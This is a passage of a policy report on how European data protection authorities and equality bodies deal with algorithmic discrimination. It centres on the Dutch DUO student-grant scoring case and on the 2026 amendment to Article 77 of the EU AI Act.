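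| Sanctions | Binding orders and fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover | From non-binding rulings (Netherlands, France) to a ban backed by a fine (Finland) |
| Whom it protects | Anyone whose personal data an organisation processes | People treated worse because of a protected characteristic |

Discrimination by software usually concerns both data protection authorities and equality bodies, while other complaints may concern only one. If a landlord's software rejects a tenant because of a mistaken debt record, the data protection authority can help but the equality body cannot, because being wrongly listed as a debtor is not a protected characteristic. The equality body would normally handle a complaint about a benefits inspector who insults a family because of its origin, and there may be no data processing for the data protection authority to examine.

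### A proposal to warn each other

In a 2018 study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius recommended that data protection authorities and equality bodies exchange warnings and knowledge. If a data protection authority learns during an inspection that a company uses a system that could discriminate, it could alert the equality body. The equality body could explain to the data protection authority which risks of discrimination to look for.

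The study also suggested that data protection authorities and equality bodies learn from each other's experience, since data protection authorities already knew how to bring in specialists. Belgium's data protection authority, for example, had asked researchers at the University of Leuven to examine how Facebook tracks people. Equality bodies could hire computer scientists too, for one project or permanently. These scientists need not be AI experts, because comparing a system's inputs with its outputs is often enough to reveal a problem.

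Zuiderveen Borgesius wanted equality bodies involved before a system makes any decisions. He suggested that public bodies discuss planned systems with them, and that equality bodies take part in procurement so that the government buys only software that outsiders can audit. He cited a voluntary network of regulators, which the European Data Protection Supervisor had proposed in 2016, as a possible model for cooperation.

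The proposal's weakness is that nobody has to send a warning. The GDPR also binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, so an inspector who finds something suspicious in a company's files may need a legal basis for passing it on. General advice is easier to share. In Britain, the equality commission and the data protection regulator were both partners in the government's Fairness Innovation Challenge of 2023, which funded projects to reduce bias in AI systems. That kind of cooperation helps developers who want to comply, but it doesn't give equality bodies evidence against non-compliant developers.

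### How DUO chose which students to visit

The Dutch government pays students more if they live away from their parents. In 2024, the basic grant for vocational students was €296.51 a month for those who had moved out and €90.85 for those living at home, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024). From 2012 to June 2023, the agency that pays the grants, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), used a scoring system to look for students who claimed the higher grant while living at home.

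DUO gave each student between 0 and 180 points. Age and distance from the parents' home together set the starting score, with more points for younger students and those living nearby. DUO then multiplied this score by a factor for the type of education: 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher ones, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A starting score of 100 would become 120 for a student on a basic vocational course and 80 for a university student.

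Caseworkers reviewed the list, focusing on the students with the highest scores, and decided whom to visit. They skipped student housing and tended to select people who lived with relatives. Private contractors then visited unannounced and could question the neighbours if nobody answered. DUO only had to show it was plausible that a student did not live at the registered address, not prove that they lived with their parents. It then reclaimed about €2,000 for each year and could add a fine of up to half that sum, or all of it for a repeat offence.

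No rule mentioned origin, and the system used no machine learning. But adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average than those whose parents have no migration background, so students from these families were likely to get more points for living near their parents. A student lodging with an aunt was also more likely to receive a visit than one in a student house.

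### From 32 lawyers to national statistics

Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023. The broadcaster NOS and the investigative platform Investico spoke to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students over the previous ten years, according to DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog investigates alleged student finance body bias* (2023). The lawyers' figures, which Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces* reproduces, indicated that 367 clients, or 97.6%, had a migration background. (Algorithm Audit is a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms.)

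Students who hire a lawyer may not be typical of the students DUO visited, so the figure could not show how often DUO selected each group. Even so, it alarmed the education minister enough to stop the scoring at once and switch to random checks. The data protection authority opened an investigation in early July and visited DUO's premises. *DUO to be investigated by Data Protection Authority* (2023), in Erasmus Magazine, reported that the minister promised staff would cooperate fully and give the authority access to documents.

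The ministry also commissioned the consulting firm PwC to find out whether the checks had discriminated. PwC could not obtain data on students' own migration backgrounds in time for its report, *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs*, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. It concluded that students in neighbourhoods with a high share had probably been checked more often than their risk profile justified. The minister set out the findings in a letter to parliament of 1 March 2024 (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*) and apologised for indirect discrimination. DUO and the ministry had never properly justified the criteria and had not acted on warnings between 2010 and 2022.

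Neighbourhood data tend to make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose DUO visits 6% of students with a migration background and 1% of other students. It then visits 4% of all students in a neighbourhood where 60% have a migration background, and 1.5% in a neighbourhood where 10% do. The ratio between the neighbourhoods is 2.7, but the ratio between the two groups of students is 6.

A few months later, Statistics Netherlands, which holds information on where people and their parents were born, supplied better data for a follow-up study, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*. The data gave totals by origin, without individual records. According to a later letter from the minister, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) of 11 November, DUO had classed students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice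 as often as students of Dutch origin, and its caseworkers had selected them for a visit six times as often. The researchers found no sign that individual officials had discriminated deliberately. The rule to skip student housing may explain part of the increase.

DUO could have discovered part of the problem much earlier. In 2014 and 2017 it had also checked random samples of students, which gave it the kind of data Amsterdam lacked for its welfare model. When researchers compared the criteria with those results, they found that age and education predicted misuse poorly. Distance predicted it to some extent, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher education. DUO had largely stopped checking those students after most of them lost the grant in 2015.

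### Searching for bias without data on origin

Few organisations can ask a national statistics office for help. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that needs no information on origin to the DUO data. The software starts with all students in one group. It repeatedly picks the group whose members' results vary most, in this case whether DUO had classed them as high-risk, and splits it into two, each made up of students with similar characteristics. The final step is to test whether the group with the most high-risk students differs significantly from everyone else.

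A search like this will nearly always find a group that looks unusual. The researchers therefore form the groups using one part of the data, test them on another, and require stronger evidence when they test more groups. With ten groups, for example, the usual 5% limit on false alarms becomes 0.5% for each.

The software identified a group with more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and more students aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This fits the official totals for students with a non-European background. But DUO had calculated its scores from education, age and distance, so the search largely rediscovered DUO's own rules. Only the official statistics showed that those rules put students of non-European origin at a disadvantage. Holstege and colleagues describe the method as a starting point for human experts. An equality body could use it to decide which groups to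 ask about, but not to prove a case.

### What the authorities could do for the students

The Dutch data protection authority found in a report published on 11 November 2024 that DUO had violated the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Computable, a Dutch IT news site, reports that the authority found the selection discriminatory, and the processing of the students' data therefore unlawful, because DUO had no objective justification for its criteria and had never evaluated the algorithm. This reasoning applies the link between data protection law and anti-discrimination law that Hacker proposed in 2018.

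The data protection authority's finding came 16 months after its investigation began and eight months after the minister had admitted indirect discrimination. It added to that admission because the authority could object to a criterion that equality law does not cover. According to Computable, the authority regarded the unjustified use of the criteria as direct discrimination and the effect on students with a migration background as indirect discrimination. The minister had found no direct discrimination. A government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house, confirms that type of education is not a protected characteristic under the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act. A vocational student with no migration background who was visited because of their course would therefore have had a case under data protection law but not under that act.

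The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework for testing risk profiles in 2021, while DUO was still using its scores, but neither DUO nor the ministry applied it. The Institute was also poorly placed to hear the students' complaints. Bamenga and Soepboer (2024) pointed out in a parliamentary motion, *Motie van de leden Bamenga en Soepboer*, that the act excludes unilateral government action, such as imposing a fine, so people cannot take complaints about such action to the Institute. They cited more than 800 discrimination complaints about government action in 2022. The Institute could, however, rule on Facebook's job adverts because showing them is a service.

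Students had to go to court instead, and some spent years there before winning. On 29 October 2024, a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection was discriminatory, and annulled the decision against the student. The ruling settled one case, while about 80 others were pending and thousands of students had never appealed or had already lost.

Only the minister could help all the affected students at once. In the letter of 11 November, the minister announced that DUO would cancel every fine and repayment that resulted from the scoring system, for an expected 10,000 students, without requiring them to apply. This cost more than €47 million, plus €14 million for administration. The minister accepted that some students who had cheated would get their money back, because the only evidence against them was unlawful.

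The minister later accepted that the state was liable because DUO had breached the ban on discrimination, the GDPR and, during the visits, the right to privacy (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2 April 2026). About 10,000 people who had been penalised will be offered €2,000 plus interest in compensation. They can choose an individual assessment instead, but must then prove their losses and may end up with less. About 12,000 people who had a visit but no penalty will be offered €500. Up to 4,000 others, whom DUO visited during trials between 2009 and 2012, must come forward themselves because DUO has no accurate list of them.

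The government expects this scheme to cost €80 million, half of it for administration, and to finish in 2030. DUO is handling the claims itself, although some former students doubted that it would be objective. It has also been developing a new checking method. The minister said in 2024 that random checks could not be permanent, because they find less misuse and send inspectors to more honest students than a good risk profile would. Amnesty International fears that a new risk-based system will discriminate again, since the Netherlands has no binding rules for such systems.

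### Article 77 before and after the 2026 amendment

Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives equality bodies a way to obtain evidence about AI systems. It would probably not have helped with DUO's fixed scoring rules, which are unlikely to count as AI. For systems that do, the 2026 amending regulation changed how the article works, as the official list of amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows:

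| | As adopted in 2024 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask for documents | National authorities that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies and data protection authorities | The same |
| Which systems | High-risk systems listed in Annex III | Any system with records under the Act |
| Whom they ask | Not specified, so they could ask the company | The market surveillance authority |
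| Time limit for access | None | "Without undue delay" |
| Tests of a high-risk system | On a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority, if the documents are not enough | The same |

The original version of Article 77 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 but never took effect, because the amendment entered into force six days earlier.

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), one of nine Irish bodies with rights under Article 77, had objected to the new route while it was still a proposal. In its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government dated 8 December, IHREC warned that the market surveillance authority would become a gatekeeper. It said the extra step could cause delays, burden authorities that already had limited capacity, and allow them to filter the information. IHREC wanted equality bodies to keep the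 right to ask providers and deployers directly, but it welcomed the extension beyond Annex III.

Suppose a rejected job applicant complains to an equality body about a CV screener. The equality body wants the "bias profile" that the draft European standard would require. It must ask the market surveillance authority, which may have to request the file from the software company, check it for confidential material and pass it on. In Ireland, an applicant normally has six months to bring a discrimination claim. A few weeks' delay at each step could use up much of that time, and the article does not specify a number of days.

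There is still a good case for a single contact point. Without one, a company selling the same screener across the EU could receive separate requests from dozens of bodies, nine of them in Ireland alone. The market surveillance authority is also more likely to know which documents a company must have. IHREC itself asked for a single national gateway, through which the nine bodies would share notifications and avoid duplicate requests. The amended article goes further by making the bodies' access under the Act depend on another authority.

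Lawmakers met some of the objections. The market surveillance authority "shall grant" access, subject to the article's conditions, and must request documents from the company where necessary. The authorities must cooperate closely and exchange information, which makes part of the 2018 proposal a legal duty, though one between equality bodies and market surveillance authorities. According to the preamble, fundamental rights authorities keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly from companies. A data protection authority can therefore still use the GDPR instead of the new route, but an equality body without such powers in national law has to rely on the new route.

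Requests must also be necessary for the equality body's work, and Article 77 does not specify who decides if the two authorities disagree about this. That matters less if the market surveillance authority's staff understand discrimination cases. IHREC suggested that they refer possible risks to fundamental rights before deciding whether a company has broken the Act, so that equality bodies can help assess those risks.

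IHREC argued that documents should count as insufficient if they omit, for example, error rates by protected characteristic, or if lawyers cannot understand them. The equality body could then ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. This may be the most valuable part of Article 77, because testing would produce the comparison between groups that claimants usually lack. But companies need not have the main technical documents for high-risk systems such as CV screeners until December 2027, so equality bodies will have little to request before then.

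### Complaints about the largest platforms

Under the amended Article 75 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office replaces national market surveillance authorities as the sole enforcer of the Act against providers of AI built into the largest online platforms, including Facebook. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that places targeted job adverts, so Meta's ad delivery system may come under the high-risk rules when they start to apply.

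If the Dutch Institute then suspected that Meta had not examined its data for bias, it could complain to the AI Office, which can choose whether to investigate. It could instead persuade the Dutch market surveillance authority to send a request through the country's single point of contact. That request must name the company, describe the facts and give sufficient reasons for suspecting a breach. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. If it does act, it sends progress reports to the contact point, not the Institute.

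The AI Office has powers that neither the Dutch nor the French equality body had in the job advert cases. It can enter Meta's premises in the EU, order the company to explain its system, impose fines, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until Meta complies. The AI Office must also publish its decisions.

The AI Office's responsibility is limited to the AI Act. An equality body can still rule under national equality law, and a data protection authority can still apply the GDPR, although complaints about Meta's data processing usually go to the Irish authority because Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland. An employer that advertises on Facebook also stays under national supervision. One biased job advert could therefore involve an equality body, the Irish data protection authority, the AI Office and a national market surveillance authority at the same time.

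These authorities cannot always pool what they learn. For AI in very large platforms, the AI Office starts from the risk assessments and audits that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires. But under the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the authorities may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which a company under investigation has little reason to do.

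### Stronger equality bodies

Two EU directives from 2024 address the weakness on the equality bodies' side. Directive 2024/1499 covers discrimination based on ethnic origin and workplace discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, among other things. Directive 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination at work. EU countries had until 19 June 2026 to write both into national law.

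The directives require governments to give equality bodies independence, enough staff, money and technical resources, and effective rights of access to the information and documents needed to establish whether discrimination has occurred. The AI Act's preamble leaves other laws of this kind intact. Where a country has given its equality body the power to demand documents from companies, the body can get them directly when it investigates a CV screener. In other countries, Article 77 of the Act may be the body's only way to get the system's documentation.

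IHREC wanted governments to use Article 14 of both directives, which deals with cooperation, to set up formal channels between equality bodies, data protection authorities and market surveillance authorities. It also argued that Article 77 gives equality bodies new work, such as taking part in technical tests, and that governments must fund it. Equality bodies gain little from either law if they receive model documentation but have no staff who can understand it.

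### Has cooperation changed outcomes?

The evidence so far consists of a few cases, with no comparison between authorities that worked together and those that did not. In Finland, the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal and the Data Protection Ombudsman reached complementary decisions about the same lender, but in separate proceedings. In the Dutch job advert case, the complainants had to approach the equality body and the data protection authority themselves.

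The DUO case supports sharing data more than it supports joint enforcement. Auditors could only infer the disparity from neighbourhoods until Statistics Netherlands supplied totals that let them measure it. The minister then concluded that the bias seemed even stronger than PwC's work had suggested, but had already stopped the scoring and apologised. The court's ruling on the evidence probably did more than the totals to bring about the repayments, since the minister expected to lose the remaining cases too.

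A warning system might also have helped in this case. DUO and the ministry had received signs of bias for more than a decade and had the results of two random samples, but outside authorities began to investigate only after the journalists had published. According to Holstege and colleagues, the data protection authority's chair has since warned that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in the Dutch government's executive agencies. If DUO had been required to send its sample results to the Institute or the data protection authority in 2014, either could have asked why DUO was still giving students points for their age and type of education.
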